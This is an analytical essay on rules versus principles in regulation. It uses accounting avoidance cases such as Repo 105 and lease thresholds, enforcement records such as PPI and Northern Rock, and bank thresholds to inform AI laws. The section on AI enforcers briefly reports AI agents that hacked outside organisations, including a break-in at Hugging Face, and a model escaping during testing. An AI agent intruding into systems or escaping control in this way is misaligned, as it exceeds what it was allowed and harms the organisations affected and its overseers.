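| Assets | 1,000 | 1,000 | 800 |
| Debts | 950 | 950 | 750 |
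| Shareholders' equity | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Assets ÷ equity | 20 | 20 | 16 |

The bank in the last column still owes $950 million, because it has to pay back the $200 million from the repo. The bottom row shows leverage, a ratio that investors were watching closely in 2008. Lehman used Repo 105 to move $38.6 billion off its balance sheet at the end of the fourth quarter of 2007, $49.1 billion a quarter later and $50.38 billion the quarter after that. On that last date, it reported leverage of 12.1 by its own narrower measure, compared with the 13.9 it would have reported without Repo 105.

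The deals cost more than ordinary repos, and the lenders usually hadn't asked for the extra bonds. Martin Kelly, a former financial controller at Lehman, told Valukas that Lehman's only motive was to shrink its balance sheet.

People disagree about whether Lehman exploited a precise rule or a loose test. The accounting standard, FAS 140, let a company record a sale if it had given up control of the securities. A company kept control if it had both the right and the duty to buy them back and held enough cash to cover "substantially all" of the cost of replacing them. Lehman argued that it had given up control because $100 was not substantially all of $105.

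FASB's rule was probably a principle with numbers added as guidance, and Lehman treated the numbers as a fixed threshold. FASB wrote that interpreting "substantially all" required judgment, and who controls an asset is a question of substance. In the same paragraph, FASB gave figures of 98% and 102% as typical of deals in which the borrower keeps control, and said that other arrangements typically fell well outside them. Lehman's accounting policy turned this into a fixed minimum of 105% for bonds. Richard Fuld, Lehman's former chief executive, called the deals sales "as mandated by the accounting rule" in testimony to Congress that ForexLive published, but "mandated" is too strong because the passage requires judgment.

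Lehman also needed a lawyer's opinion that the deals were true sales, because the standard required the bonds to be beyond the reach of its creditors even if it went bankrupt. It could not get one from an American law firm, but the London firm Linklaters gave one under English law. Lehman therefore ran the deals through its London subsidiary, sending American bonds there first. An AI developer might also be able to choose a jurisdiction where a legal term is read in its favor.

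Valukas did not decide whether Repo 105 complied with FAS 140. He still found enough evidence to support claims against several executives, because Lehman had never told investors about the deals and had stated in its published accounts that it treated repos as borrowing. The broad duty not to mislead investors therefore applied even if the deals complied with the rule.

CFA Institute's *The End to Misleading 105s* (2011) describes FASB's proposal to change the test, which the board adopted that April. Whether a bank keeps control of the securities now depends on its agreement to buy them back, regardless of the amount of collateral. This means a bank can't record a loan as a sale by adding a few more bonds.

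### What researchers found when the wording was looser

These cases show how companies get around precise rules, but not whether companies behave better under looser ones. Nelson, Elliott and Tarpley (2002) studied both kinds of rules in *Evidence from auditors about managers' and auditors' earnings management decisions*. They asked 253 auditors from one of the five largest accounting firms to describe times when a client had tried to manage its earnings, meaning to push reported profit up or down through its accounting. The auditors described 515 attempts.

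Managers tended to restructure transactions to fit precise standards, but under imprecise ones they tended to leave the transaction alone and argue for a convenient judgment, for example about how many customers would fail to pay. Auditors were less likely to demand a correction in both cases. This suggests that looser wording changes how managers avoid a rule but doesn't necessarily stop them. The study can't show which kind of standard leads to more attempts to avoid the rules, because the auditors chose which cases to describe and could describe only the ones they had noticed.

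Experiments can test this more directly, because researchers can give similar people the same transaction under different wording. *Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Accounting Standards* (Agoglia, Doupnik and Tsakumis, 2011) reports two experiments with senior finance executives. In the first, 96 executives decided how to report a lease that could reasonably be kept on or off the balance sheet. One group had the American test, in which a lease counts as a capital lease if it lasts at least 75% of the asset's life. The other had the international wording at the time, which referred to "the major part" of the asset's life. Of the executives given the 75% threshold, 61% kept the lease off the balance sheet, compared with 15% of those given the looser wording.

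The executives with the looser standard also agreed with one another more, although critics of principles-based standards usually predict the opposite. A likely reason for both results is that executives worried about someone challenging their judgment later. *How Principles-Based Accounting Standards Impact Litigation* (2017), a review by the consulting firm Brattle, suggests that fear of lawsuits may explain why executives in lease studies generally reported less aggressively under looser standards. Under a 75% test, executives don't have this worry about a lease at 74%, because they can point to the threshold.

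Agoglia and colleagues also varied the strength of the company's audit committee, the group of directors who oversee its accounts. A strong committee made executives report less aggressively under the precise standard but made no difference under the looser one, perhaps because the looser wording had already made most of them cautious. The experiment therefore doesn't support the common view that looser standards depend on strong audit committees.

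Jamal and Tan (2010), in *Joint Effects of Principles-Based versus Rules-Based Standards and Auditor Type*, gave experienced financial managers a reason to keep a lease off the balance sheet and varied both the standard and the kind of auditor the managers would face. The looser standard reduced aggressive reporting when the auditor also cared about principles, but not when the auditor mainly looked for compliance with rules or mainly wanted to please the client.

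Both experiments used hypothetical leases, and nobody stood to lose a bonus or face a lawsuit. The managers also had to classify a lease whose terms were already set, while real companies negotiate the lease with the accounting in mind. Studies of published accounts avoid these problems, though researchers can't control which companies use which standard.

*Financial Reporting Outcomes under Rules-Based and Principles-Based Accounting Standards* (Collins and colleagues, 2012) compared 32 large companies that used American standards with 32 similar ones that used international standards. In 2009, the median company in the American group put 3% of its leases on the balance sheet, compared with 10% in the international group. Ten of the American group put none there, compared with four of the international group. The two groups leased about as much overall, so the gap probably came from how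 they wrote or classified their leases. But the gap was small compared with the one in the experiment, and even under the looser international standards, the median company kept 90% of its leases off the balance sheet.

*The standard-setters' toolkit* (Henderson and O'Brien, 2017) reports even less encouraging results. It covers retailers and transportation companies, which lease a lot, in Australia, Britain, Canada and the United States. Its main period includes Australia and Britain's switch from national standards to international ones, which changed the wording of the rules. Neither leaving out the bright lines nor explicitly telling companies to apply a principle materially increased the use of capital leases.

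This is probably the best evidence on what new wording does by itself, because it follows real companies through a change in the standard. One explanation is that accountants applying the international lease standard often had the American 75% and 90% tests in mind, so they still read "substantially all" as about 90%. Deleting a number from an AI law may achieve just as little if developers and their lawyers keep using the number to interpret the vaguer words.

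In *Principles-Based Standards and Earnings Attributes*, Folsom and colleagues (2017) found that American companies whose accounts depended more on principles-based standards reported earnings that were more informative to investors. This gives some support to such standards, because it is evidence that managers don't use all of their freedom to mislead. But a company's line of business largely determines which standards apply to it, so some of the difference may come from the business itself. The study also measures average earnings quality, which can be high even if a few companies hide large debts.

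In a later experiment, *Standard Precision and Aggressive Financial Reporting* tested whether the effect of a precise standard depends on when managers get their rewards. With short-term incentives, the precise standard led to more aggressive reporting, as in the earlier work. With long-term incentives, managers using the precise standard reported lower current income than those using the looser one. A precise standard can therefore push reported profits up or down, and may make it easier for managers to get the result they want.

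*How do auditors' use of industry norms differentially impact management evaluations* (Boyle, 2024) describes an experiment with 191 managers. Under looser standards, the managers thought better of an audit when the auditor supported a position by citing what other companies in the industry did. This makes sense because common practice is one of the few things people can check a judgment against. But relying on industry norms could also perpetuate a bad practice. If every retailer treats 89.9% as safe, an auditor who appeals to those norms will too.

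### Avoidance and fraud under principles

Britain tried to end the use of orphan subsidiaries by adopting broad principles. The Companies Act 1989 greatly broadened the definition of a subsidiary to cover any business in which the parent had a "participating interest" and over which it actually exercised control. According to McBarnet, legislators refused to define these terms further so that nobody could look for gaps in the definition. A new accounting standard, FRS 5, required companies to report the substance of their transactions, a doctrine lawyers call substance over form.

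Companies responded with deadlocked joint ventures. Two companies would each take half of a new business and claim that neither controlled it, so the venture and its debts appeared in neither company's main accounts. The rule's wording was far broader than before, but a lawyer could still read it closely and design a company that fell outside it.

Companies can also use court decisions made under a principle to design later schemes. In the British tax case *Ramsay*, the judges considered the real effect of a circle of loans and share deals as a whole. They remarked that the whole scheme was over by lunch and had no business purpose. Later schemes ran longer, left some chance of a different outcome, and came with carefully written minutes that recorded a business purpose.

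The British enforcement body could also override literal compliance when accounts did not give a "true and fair view". By 2001 it had never used that power against creative compliance, and it had used FRS 5 only once, against a small company. It held back because of the risks of enforcing broad requirements in court. With so little enforcement, it is hard to tell whether British principles failed because of their wording or because companies had little to fear from them.

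Outright fraud is different from creative compliance. The German payments company Wirecard reported under international standards, often described as principles-based, until it collapsed in 2020 after admitting that €1.9 billion of its cash probably did not exist. Cases like this show that principles-based accounting doesn't prevent fraud, but they provide little evidence about whether it reduces creative compliance. A fake bank balance violates any accounting standard, and an auditor who confirmed the balance directly with the bank would have helped.

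There is also a theoretical argument for keeping some rules. Chicago Booth's *A Guide for More Accurate, Transparent Financial Reporting* describes a model by Pingyang Gao, Haresh Sapra and Hao Xue in which the right kind of standard depends on how strong the evidence about a company's accounts is. A principle works better when the evidence is strong enough, because an auditor's judgment adds useful information. With weak evidence, a manager can influence that judgment too easily, so a rule gives better protection. The model is highly simplified, but it fits what Nelson and colleagues found about managers who argue for convenient judgments. It also suggests caution about using principles in AI laws, because regulators often have little evidence beyond what the developer gives them.

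### What makes a line easy to avoid

Companies did not avoid every precise rule with the same ease. In the cases where avoidance was easiest, three conditions tended to occur together:

- **The company controls the quantity.** Lehman chose how many bonds to hand over, and a company can negotiate its rent.
- **Small movements are cheap.** Getting from 90% to 89.9% costs very little, and the business goes on exactly as before.
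- **Nobody else can measure the quantity.** Outsiders depend on the company's own figures, or on an auditor who sees only what the company provides.

| Line | What the company could adjust | What it cost | Who else could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% test for leases | Rent, guarantees, assumed interest rate | About $1,920 a year in the example | The auditor |
| 3% outside equity | Where the money came from and on what terms | Finding about $11.5 million for a $383 million purchase | The auditor, if it saw the side agreement |
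| Half of expected losses | How losses were divided, and the forecast itself | The price of a small note | The auditor, using the bank's forecast |
| Collateral for a repo | How many bonds to hand over | A slightly more expensive loan for about a week | The auditor; each lender saw only its own deals |

A line can be precise without meeting these conditions. An airline controls how long it leases its planes, and nobody outside the company needs to know the terms. But shortening a lease from ten years to 12 months is a large change with real costs, so the new lease standards are much harder to avoid than the old ones were. A company that does shorten its leases this way also gives up some of the long-term commitment that the standard is meant to make it report.

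The conditions apply equally well to a numerical threshold in an AI law. A developer that can get a model under the threshold by changing a definition or an estimate is much like a company choosing the interest rate for a lease, while one that would have to build a worse model is more like the airline.

Lawmakers can sometimes keep the number and weaken one of the conditions. Lehman had to look good on only one day per quarter, so a deal that lasted seven to ten days was enough. If Lehman had reported its average balance sheet for the quarter, moving $50 billion off it for ten of the 91 days would have lowered the figure by only about $5.5 billion. To get the full effect, Lehman would have had to keep the bonds off its books, and pay the extra cost, for the entire quarter.

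## Enforcing requirements that rest on judgement

A well-worded principle does little if companies have nothing to fear from breaking it, which may be why Britain's broad accounting principles did so little to stop creative compliance. To enforce any requirement, officials have to detect a breach and prove it to a court or tribunal. The company must also have had fair notice, meaning it could have worked out in advance that the law forbade what it did.

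Detecting a breach depends mainly on whether the facts reach anyone outside the company. Precise wording helps less than people tend to assume. Police catch speeding drivers because the drivers have to pass the radar gun. A 72-hour deadline for AI developers to report accidents is equally precise, but a regulator who never hears about an accident can't know that the report is late. Breaches of a vague duty to treat customers fairly can be easier to spot, because angry customers complain.

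Rules have a clearer advantage in that breaches are easier to prove. An official needs only two dates to prove that a report was late. To prove that a risk assessment was inadequate, the official must establish what the developer did, then persuade a judge that a competent developer would have done more, probably against the developer's paid expert witnesses. This advantage disappears when a company stops just short of the line. Nobody could prove a breach of the old 90% lease test against a company at 89.9%, whereas a principle would at least let an official argue about what the lease really was.

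Companies can learn what a rule requires from its text, but for a principle they have to rely on guidance, earlier decisions or common practice in their industry. American courts take fair notice seriously. In 2012, the Supreme Court threw out indecency findings against two television networks because the Federal Communications Commission had toughened its policy after the broadcasts. Notice is rarely a problem in extreme cases. A developer that never tested for a danger its own engineers had warned about can't blame vague wording, but one that ran four tests when the regulator would have preferred six could reasonably complain that the requirement was unclear.

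### Lawsuits over accounting standards

American shareholders can sue a company whose false accounts led them to overpay for its shares. They usually do this through a securities class action, in which one shareholder sues on behalf of everyone who bought in the same period. One theory is that detailed accounting standards protect companies in these suits, because an accountant who followed the instructions has a defense and one who got them wrong can blame their complexity. A competing theory is that detailed standards help plaintiffs, because their lawyers can point to the exact provision the company broke.

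Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler (2012) tested both theories in *Rules-based accounting standards and litigation*. They scored American standards for bright lines, exceptions, a large volume of guidance and a high level of detail. They then looked at restatements, in which companies publish corrected accounts, and at shareholder class actions. Shareholders sued less often when the standards involved were more rules-based, but the type of standard had no clear connection with how the suits ended.

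The first result supports the theory that detailed rules protect companies. Mergenthaler gave two reasons in *Study*, an article on the accounting site Going Concern. A company that breaks a complicated rule can plausibly call it an innocent mistake, while a judgment made under a principle is easier to second-guess. Plaintiffs also have only public information until a judge decides whether to dismiss the case, so it is hard for them to allege a specific violation.

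The second result is harder to interpret because lawyers choose which suits to bring. If they file only the strong cases about detailed standards, those cases may succeed as often as any others. Equal success rates are therefore weak evidence of how judges treat rules and principles.

In a later paper, *Explaining Rules-Based Characteristics in US GAAP*, Donelson, McInnis and Mergenthaler warned that the detail of a standard is difficult to separate from the complexity of the transactions it covers. A mistake about a complicated financial contract may look innocent however the standard is worded, so the standard's detail may not be the cause.

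Fewer lawsuits don't necessarily mean better compliance. If executives in the lease experiment by Agoglia and colleagues were more cautious because they feared a challenge, the legal risk that companies dislike about principles is part of why principles work. The University of Iowa's *Study finds rules-based accounting standards shield firms from litigation* concluded that a move to international standards might expose American companies to more lawsuits.

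The finding applies only partly to AI. Under the state AI laws, attorneys general seek the penalties, and they can demand internal documents before they sue, so a lack of private information should hinder them less than it does shareholders. A developer could still claim that it made an honest mistake about a complicated reporting rule.

### Britain's record with principles

Britain provides the longest test of whether a regulator can enforce principles. The Financial Services Authority (FSA) had 11 principles, each about a sentence long, alongside a handbook of detailed rules. One principle required a firm to act with integrity, and another to "pay due regard to the interests of its customers and treat them fairly". In 2007, the FSA announced that it would rely more on the principles and less on the rules.

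That September, the mortgage lender Northern Rock ran out of money. It had funded its loans largely by borrowing from financial markets, which stopped lending in August. The Bank of England had to step in, and customers queued outside branches to withdraw their savings. According to The CFO's *Risk lessons from the FSA*, an FSA panel had decided eighteen months earlier that Northern Rock needed only the lightest supervision, and had lengthened the gap between its major reviews from two years to three.

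The FSA's internal auditors investigated its supervision of Northern Rock and published a summary in March 2008. The FSA's *UK's Financial Services Authority moves to enhance supervision* reports their findings that supervisors had not pressed the bank's managers hard enough about the weakness in its business model, and that the supervisors' own managers had not properly checked their work. Too few people were supervising the bank, and the FSA had not made full use of the information it had. *FSA admits Northern Rock failures and launches reforms* reports that officials also did not record key meetings.

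These failings had little to do with how the FSA worded its requirements. Its head of internal audit, Rosemary Hilary, said the framework was sound and the problem was mainly how staff had applied it. The board reaffirmed its support for principles and added that better supervision might not have saved the bank. The FSA was judging itself, less than a year after committing publicly to the policy, so its defense of principles deserves some suspicion. But its remedies were consistent with its explanation. They included a minimum number of supervisors for each major firm, a group of specialists to check their work, and more attention to whether firms had enough cash to pay their immediate debts.

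By March 2009, the FSA was much less confident. Its chairman, Adair Turner, published a review of the banking crisis that criticized the regulator's earlier faith in markets to correct themselves and in senior managers to understand their own risks. The Turner Review called for both more intensive supervision and tougher numerical requirements, including a cap on leverage. The same month, the FSA's chief executive, Hector Sants, said that "a principles-based approach does not work with individuals who have no principles". Britain moved back toward numerical requirements, at least for bank solvency.

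The FSA continued to use principles to protect customers, which led to its most important court case. Payment protection insurance (PPI) covers a borrower's loan repayments if, for example, the borrower can't work. Banks sold it widely, often to people it didn't suit. The Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints against financial firms, upheld 89% of the PPI complaints it handled in the year to March 2009. In August 2010, the FSA published a list of common sales failings and told firms to take it into account when deciding complaints. Some items on the list went beyond the detailed rules and rested on the principles, and the British Bankers' Association sued.

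The banks had two main arguments. The first was that customers could not sue over a breach of the principles, so such a breach should not lead to compensation either. The second was that the FSA had already written detailed rules for selling insurance, and a firm that followed them had done its duty. For example, many customers paid the whole premium up front and got back less than a proportionate share if they repaid the loan early. The rules required firms to put this in a written summary, but the FSA was now telling them that they should often have mentioned it aloud as well. The banks' lawyers pointed out that firms had trained their salespeople on the published rules.

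In April 2011, the judge in *British Bankers Association v The Financial Services Authority* (Ouseley, 2011) rejected both arguments. The judge ruled that the principles are always in force and that the detailed rules only apply them to particular situations. Complying with a rule therefore doesn't excuse a breach of a principle. The FSA accepted that it could not use a principle to contradict a rule, but the judge allowed it to use a principle to add to a rule. The FSA had also told firms in its handbook for years that the principles went beyond the detailed rules, which weakened any complaint about surprise.

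The judge was particularly struck by the gaps the banks' argument would have left. No detailed insurance rule specifically prohibited selling a policy to someone the seller knew could never claim on it, or selling, without advice, a policy that cost more than it could ever pay out.

The banks accepted the ruling. By then there had been more than 1.5 million PPI complaints, according to the FSA. Fountain Court's *FSA wins landmark judicial review on PPI mis-selling* (2011) put the expected cost of the FSA's measures at between £1.1 billion and £3.2 billion. Banks eventually paid customers about £38 billion.

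The PPI case is the best evidence that a principle can have serious consequences, but it has limits. The principles had applied to insurance sales since 2005, and firms mis-sold PPI anyway, so the principles did more to compensate customers than to protect them. The ombudsman's lawyer told the court that the principles made little practical difference because the detailed rules repeated most of them. The lawyer knew of no firm that had followed every specific rule and still lost. The judge, who had seen some of the ombudsman's decisions, was less sure. The mis-selling was also unusually easy to detect because so many customers had a reason to complain.

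The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which took over this work in 2013, went further with the Consumer Duty in July 2023. The duty requires firms to "act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers". That is even broader than treating them fairly, but the FCA added more specific obligations and a great deal of guidance. Firms must also monitor the results their customers get, and their boards must review those results every year. Firms therefore regularly produce evidence about their own compliance, which the regulator can ask to see.

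The duty's early effects came through supervision rather than court cases. In late 2023, the FCA told investment platforms to stop "double dipping", which meant keeping some of the interest on customers' cash while also charging a fee to hold it. A few months later, insurers with about 80% of the market for one kind of car insurance agreed to pause sales after the FCA found that only 6% of premiums went toward claims. The FCA did not need a new rule against either practice. But older insurance rules also required fair value, so the second result can't be attributed to the duty alone. It is still unclear in 2026 whether the duty has made customers better off overall, partly because it applied to nearly the whole market at once and left no obvious comparison group.

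### Blaming the principles or the regulator

After the financial crisis, many people concluded that principles-based regulation had failed. Cristie Ford, a legal scholar, argued in 2010 that it could still work if regulators had enough staff, information and expertise to stand up to the industry. They would also have to deal with the growing complexity of financial markets and hear from people beyond the industry and its usual advisers.

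Northern Rock's supervision failed the first of these conditions. The bank had also met its numerical capital requirements, so precise rules didn't prevent its failure either. Many American banks failed in the same crisis, even though the United States has a reputation for detailed rules. The wording of British regulation therefore seems unlikely to explain all these failures.

Still, I would not treat staffing as a separate matter from the choice of principles.

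A bank supervisor can check a capital ratio in an afternoon, but judging whether a bank's business model is safe may take weeks and require someone senior enough to argue with its directors. An understaffed regulator will therefore have trouble enforcing principles before it has trouble enforcing rules. If legislators choose principles but fund only an office that can check forms, that office will probably be unable to enforce them.

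Enforcement depends on a regulator's willingness as well as its staffing. In a 2008 paper on the paradoxes of principles-based regulation, Black points out that principles need enforcement to be credible, but that too much enforcement can destroy them. If a regulator punishes every judgment it disagrees with, companies will demand detailed guidance to protect themselves, and the principles will gradually turn back into rules. Black also notes that principles work best when regulators and companies already trust each other, although advocates often expect the principles to create that trust. Before 2007 the FSA trusted companies too much, and Sants's 2009 remark was partly an admission of this.

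### What AI enforcers have to work with

The EU's AI Office has the strongest powers of any AI enforcer. It can demand documents, obtain access to a model, including its source code, and appoint independent experts to evaluate the model (Christoph, 2026, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*). In serious cases it can require a provider to withdraw a model from the market. If a provider offers to fix a problem, the Commission can make the offer legally binding. It can also interview a company's staff during an investigation (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*).

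The AI Office's staffing is less impressive. The office has more than 140 people, as Pisonero Hernández reported in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, but most do other work. The two units that handle compliance and the risks of the most advanced models had 71 staff in total in the summer of 2026, and the Commission expects to add about 40 posts in 2027, according to Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing*. Christoph cites a recommendation from the group Pour Demain for at least 160 people to supervise general-purpose models by 2030. The office can also call on a panel of 60 outside experts, and it now has a chief scientific adviser, a post that Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* earlier reported as unfilled.

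Detection has already been a problem. After an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face in July, 高 reported that Brando Benifei, who had helped steer the AI Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned about it from a company blog post. The office has since opened channels for whistleblowers, the public and businesses that build on other companies' models.

The information requests the office sent in August included extra questions for providers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler. By October the EU was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic over agents that had hacked outside organizations, though Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised doubts about whether the Act covers a model that escapes during testing. No fine had become public by early December, but the office had held the power to fine for only four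 months, so this is weak evidence about its willingness to act. Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, also produced no fines in their first year.

California relies much more on what developers choose to reveal. ARI's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), from an advocacy group that wants stronger rules, objects that the law has no systematic way to verify compliance and leaves the state dependent on journalists, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. That is a little harsh, since developers must also send the state incident reports and regular risk summaries, though they write these themselves. Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, are more favorable to the law but still think California needs to build up its capacity to evaluate models. Both the state and developers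 want experts. Of that report's contributors, one has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, one Anthropic and one OpenAI.

The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has real investigative powers. He opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face incident in August and served OpenAI with a subpoena the next month, according to the California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). In November he sued the company, alleging a public nuisance and deceptive safety claims, as Scripps News' *California AG calls OpenAI a ‘public nuisance’ in new lawsuit* (2026) reported. He could make both allegations without a transparency law. No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December.

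California officials may soon have more tools for enforcement. Newsom recently signed one law that sets up a framework for independent organizations to assess AI models, and another that creates a register of AI auditors. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) also describes recommendations for state safety standards, mandatory independent testing and a power to order an emergency shutdown. If adopted, these recommendations would take the state well beyond transparency.

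| Enforcer | Main sources of information | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Document requests, access to models, staff interviews, whistleblowers | Sent first requests in August; investigating two developers |
| California's attorney general and Office of Emergency Services | Developers' reports, subpoenas, whistleblowers | Subpoena and lawsuit against OpenAI; no known penalty under SB 53 |
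| New York's attorney general and new office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers' reports, plus any the office adds by regulation | Law takes effect in January 2027 |
| Illinois's attorney general | Developers' reports; yearly outside audits from 2028 | Law takes effect in January 2027 |

Unlike California's officials, New York's office will be able to write regulations that explain what a vague duty means before anyone breaks it. Illinois will be better able to detect violations, because its auditors will see unredacted documents.

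The size of the fine matters too. A company that cares only about money would compare the cost of complying with

expected penalty = chance of detection × chance of proof × fine

Suppose a developer has $20 billion in yearly revenue, and officials have a 20% chance of detecting a breach and a 50% chance of then proving it. The largest EU fine would be 3% of revenue, or $600 million, so the expected penalty is up to $60 million. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, so the expected penalty is up to $100,000. Even certain detection would raise that only to $500,000. A developer might commit several violations, and bad publicity could easily cost it more than the fine, but the state penalties alone would do little to deter a company of that size.

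### When officials can enforce a principle

The British cases and the research on lawsuits suggest that a principle is enforceable when most of the following are true:

- Someone other than the company can raise the alarm. PPI had millions of customers, while the people best placed to notice a poor risk assessment are usually the developer's own employees.
- The company has to keep records of how it reached its judgment, as firms do under the Consumer Duty. Otherwise officials have to reconstruct its reasoning years later.
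- The regulator has enough people with the expertise to disagree with the company, and managers who check that they do.
- Companies can learn what the principle means before they act, whether from guidance, published decisions or a safe harbor.
- The regulator is willing to bring a difficult case, and the penalty is large enough for the company to care about losing it.

AI laws meet the fourth condition partly in an unusual way, by holding developers to their own promises. A large developer in California has to follow the safety framework it published, so it can hardly claim that it had no notice of what the framework requires. Officials also have less to prove. If a developer promised to run a certain test before every release and skipped it, nobody has to decide whether its safety work was adequate in general. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) cites holding developers to their safety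 commitments as an advantage of transparency laws. The drawback is that developers choose the wording. If a company promises to test "where appropriate", officials have to interpret another principle, which the company wrote for its own convenience.

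## How requirements go out of date and who may revise them

A requirement that officials can enforce today may be useless in ten years, even with its wording unchanged. A number in it can become outdated, as when inflation shrinks the value of a sum of money or cheaper chips make a given amount of computing less unusual. Its proxy, the measurable thing used in place of what lawmakers care about, can stop tracking that target. The thing the text describes can also disappear. These problems need different repairs, and an official with the power to make one often can't make the others.

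### Numbers that drift

In 1982, the SEC began letting companies sell unregistered investments to anyone who earned more than $200,000 a year or had a net worth of more than $1 million. It assumed that people this rich could look after themselves or pay for advice. Congress later tightened the net worth test by excluding the family home, but for four decades nobody raised either figure for inflation. The SEC's staff estimated that 1.8% of American households qualified in 1983 and 18.5% in 2022.

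Drift is the easiest of these problems to fix because it only requires updating a number. A fixed threshold for training compute drifts in much the same way, since more developers can afford to cross it as chips get cheaper.

### A proxy that stopped working

After the 2008 financial crisis, Congress wanted closer supervision of banks whose failure could damage the whole economy. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 used size as a proxy for this risk and set stricter requirements for banks with at least $50 billion in assets. These included stress tests, in which the Federal Reserve estimates how a bank would cope with a severe recession.

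By 2018, many legislators agreed with the banks that the line was too low, and Congress raised it to $250 billion. Prices had risen by about 15% since 2010, which would have moved the line only to roughly $58 billion. The rest of the increase reflected a new judgment about which banks were dangerous. Congress also left the Fed free to apply stricter requirements to banks with between $100 billion and $250 billion in assets, but in 2019 the Fed put most of them in its lightest tier.

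Silicon Valley Bank, which served technology startups, grew from $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to $211 billion two years later. It put much of the new money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. About 94% of its deposits were uninsured, so its customers had a strong reason to withdraw their money at the first sign of trouble. On March 9, 2023, they withdrew more than $40 billion, and the next day regulators closed the bank, which was still below the $250 billion threshold. That weekend, the government used an exception for systemic risk to protect all of the bank's depositors, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that a bank of that size could fail safely.

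The Fed published its own review in April 2023, led by Michael Barr, its vice chair for supervision. Barr blamed the bank's managers, as well as supervisors who had been slow to see the bank's weaknesses and make it fix them. The bank had 31 unresolved warnings from supervisors, about three times as many as similar banks. Barr also blamed the looser rules of 2019 and a change in policy that made supervisors less assertive. The review estimated that under the earlier liquidity rule, the bank would have been about 9% short of the easily sold assets it needed in December 2022 and about 17% short two months later. The Fed had not planned to give the bank its first stress test until 2024.

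Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, replied that a single board member had done the review quickly and with a narrow scope, and she called for an independent investigation. Randal Quarles, who had overseen the 2019 changes, disputed that they had contributed to the failure. The critics have a point about the stress tests, since the Fed's severe scenario for 2022 assumed that interest rates would fall and so would probably have missed the bank's main problem. The liquidity figures are harder to dismiss, because a shortfall in December would have given supervisors a clear breach to act on three months before the run.

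Whoever is right about the cause, total assets were a poor measure of Silicon Valley Bank's risk, and moving the asset threshold up or down could not fix that. A bank of the same size with insured household savings and short-term bonds would have been far safer. The old $50 billion threshold would have covered Silicon Valley Bank, but mainly because it covered almost every large bank, including many that posed little risk.

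### When the subject disappears

For decades, banks tied the interest on many loans to LIBOR, an average of the rates at which large banks said they could borrow from one another. After the financial crisis, banks largely stopped lending to one another in this way, so the rates they reported became educated guesses. British regulators warned in 2017 that LIBOR might not last, and the main dollar version ended in June 2023.

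Contracts with a combined face value of more than $200 trillion referred to dollar LIBOR, and some named no workable replacement. Adjusting a number would not have fixed those contracts, because the interest rate they relied on was ending. In 2022, Congress passed a law that gave them a new rate, based on overnight loans backed by government bonds.

Legislators had almost six years' warning that LIBOR would end, but they may get much less warning of changes in how AI models are trained. For example, a duty to describe a model's pretraining data would apply to little if developers stopped pretraining their own models, and outsiders might not learn of the change for some time.

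### Principles that turn into rules

Principles can also go out of date, usually because of what officials and accountants add to them. The American accounting standard on derivatives, FAS 133, shows how this happens. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate. Before FASB issued the standard in 1998, many derivatives did not appear on balance sheets. FAS 133 rests on the simple idea that derivatives are assets or debts and that companies should report them at their current value.

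That can make a company's reported profits swing when it buys a derivative to cancel out a risk, even though its real position is steady. FASB therefore allowed special treatment, called hedge accounting, if the company expected the derivative to be "highly effective" at offsetting the risk.

FASB gave no percentage for "highly effective", so accountants settled on requiring the change in the derivative's value to be between 80% and 125% of the change it was meant to offset. A derivative that gained $79,000 against a $100,000 loss did not qualify, because the minimum was $80,000. The international standard setters wrote the same range into their standard.

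FASB also set up a group to answer accountants' questions about the standard, and the group produced well over a hundred interpretations. These and several amendments brought the material on derivatives to more than 800 pages, by common estimates. The standard included a shortcut that let a company treat a simple interest-rate contract as a perfectly effective hedge if the contract met every condition on a checklist. In 2005 and 2006, dozens of companies corrected their published accounts because they had used the shortcut for contracts that failed one of the conditions.

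In a 2003 study, the SEC staff blamed this sort of growth on exceptions, and hedge accounting was an exception to the basic idea. A principle with fewer exceptions might have stayed shorter. But the 80% line came from the vagueness of "highly effective", and words such as "material" or "adequate" in an AI law could end up with a numerical threshold in the same way. Such thresholds can also be removed, as when the international board dropped the range from a new standard that took effect in 2018.

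Guidance of this kind gives companies fair notice, but it may refer to current methods even when the law does not. This has already happened in Europe. The AI Act leaves open how much a company must change someone else's model before it takes on a provider's duties. In its 2025 guidelines, the European Commission suggested a cut-off of one-third of the compute used to train the original model. That guidance might become outdated the next time training methods change, even though the legal text could remain usable through several such changes.

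### How long a rewrite takes

The reform of lease accounting shows how slowly standard setters can move. The American and international boards took up the project in July 2006, published three rounds of proposals and issued their final standards in early 2016. Companies had to start using them in January 2019, twelve and a half years after the project began, though private American companies had until 2022. By comparison, the transformer, the design behind almost all current language models, dates only from 2017.

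The boards can act much faster when a problem is narrow. FASB changed the test behind Lehman's Repo 105 in April 2011, 13 months after Valukas published his findings. That change affected one kind of deal, which few people wanted to defend in public. The lease reform put new debts on the balance sheets of thousands of companies, which had years to object. Replacing the coverage test in an AI law would probably be more like the lease reform, because some companies would know in advance that they were losing an exemption.

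### Who can change the text

A legislature can keep the power to revise a requirement or delegate some of it. It can also build revision into the original law through a formula or an expiry date.

| Method | Speed | Who is accountable | When companies can lobby |
|---|---|---|---|
| New statute | Eight years for the $50 billion bank line | Elected legislators, who vote in public | Throughout |
| Regulations by an agency | About a year for the Fed's 2019 bank rules | Appointed officials; courts can review their decisions | While the agency drafts and takes comments |
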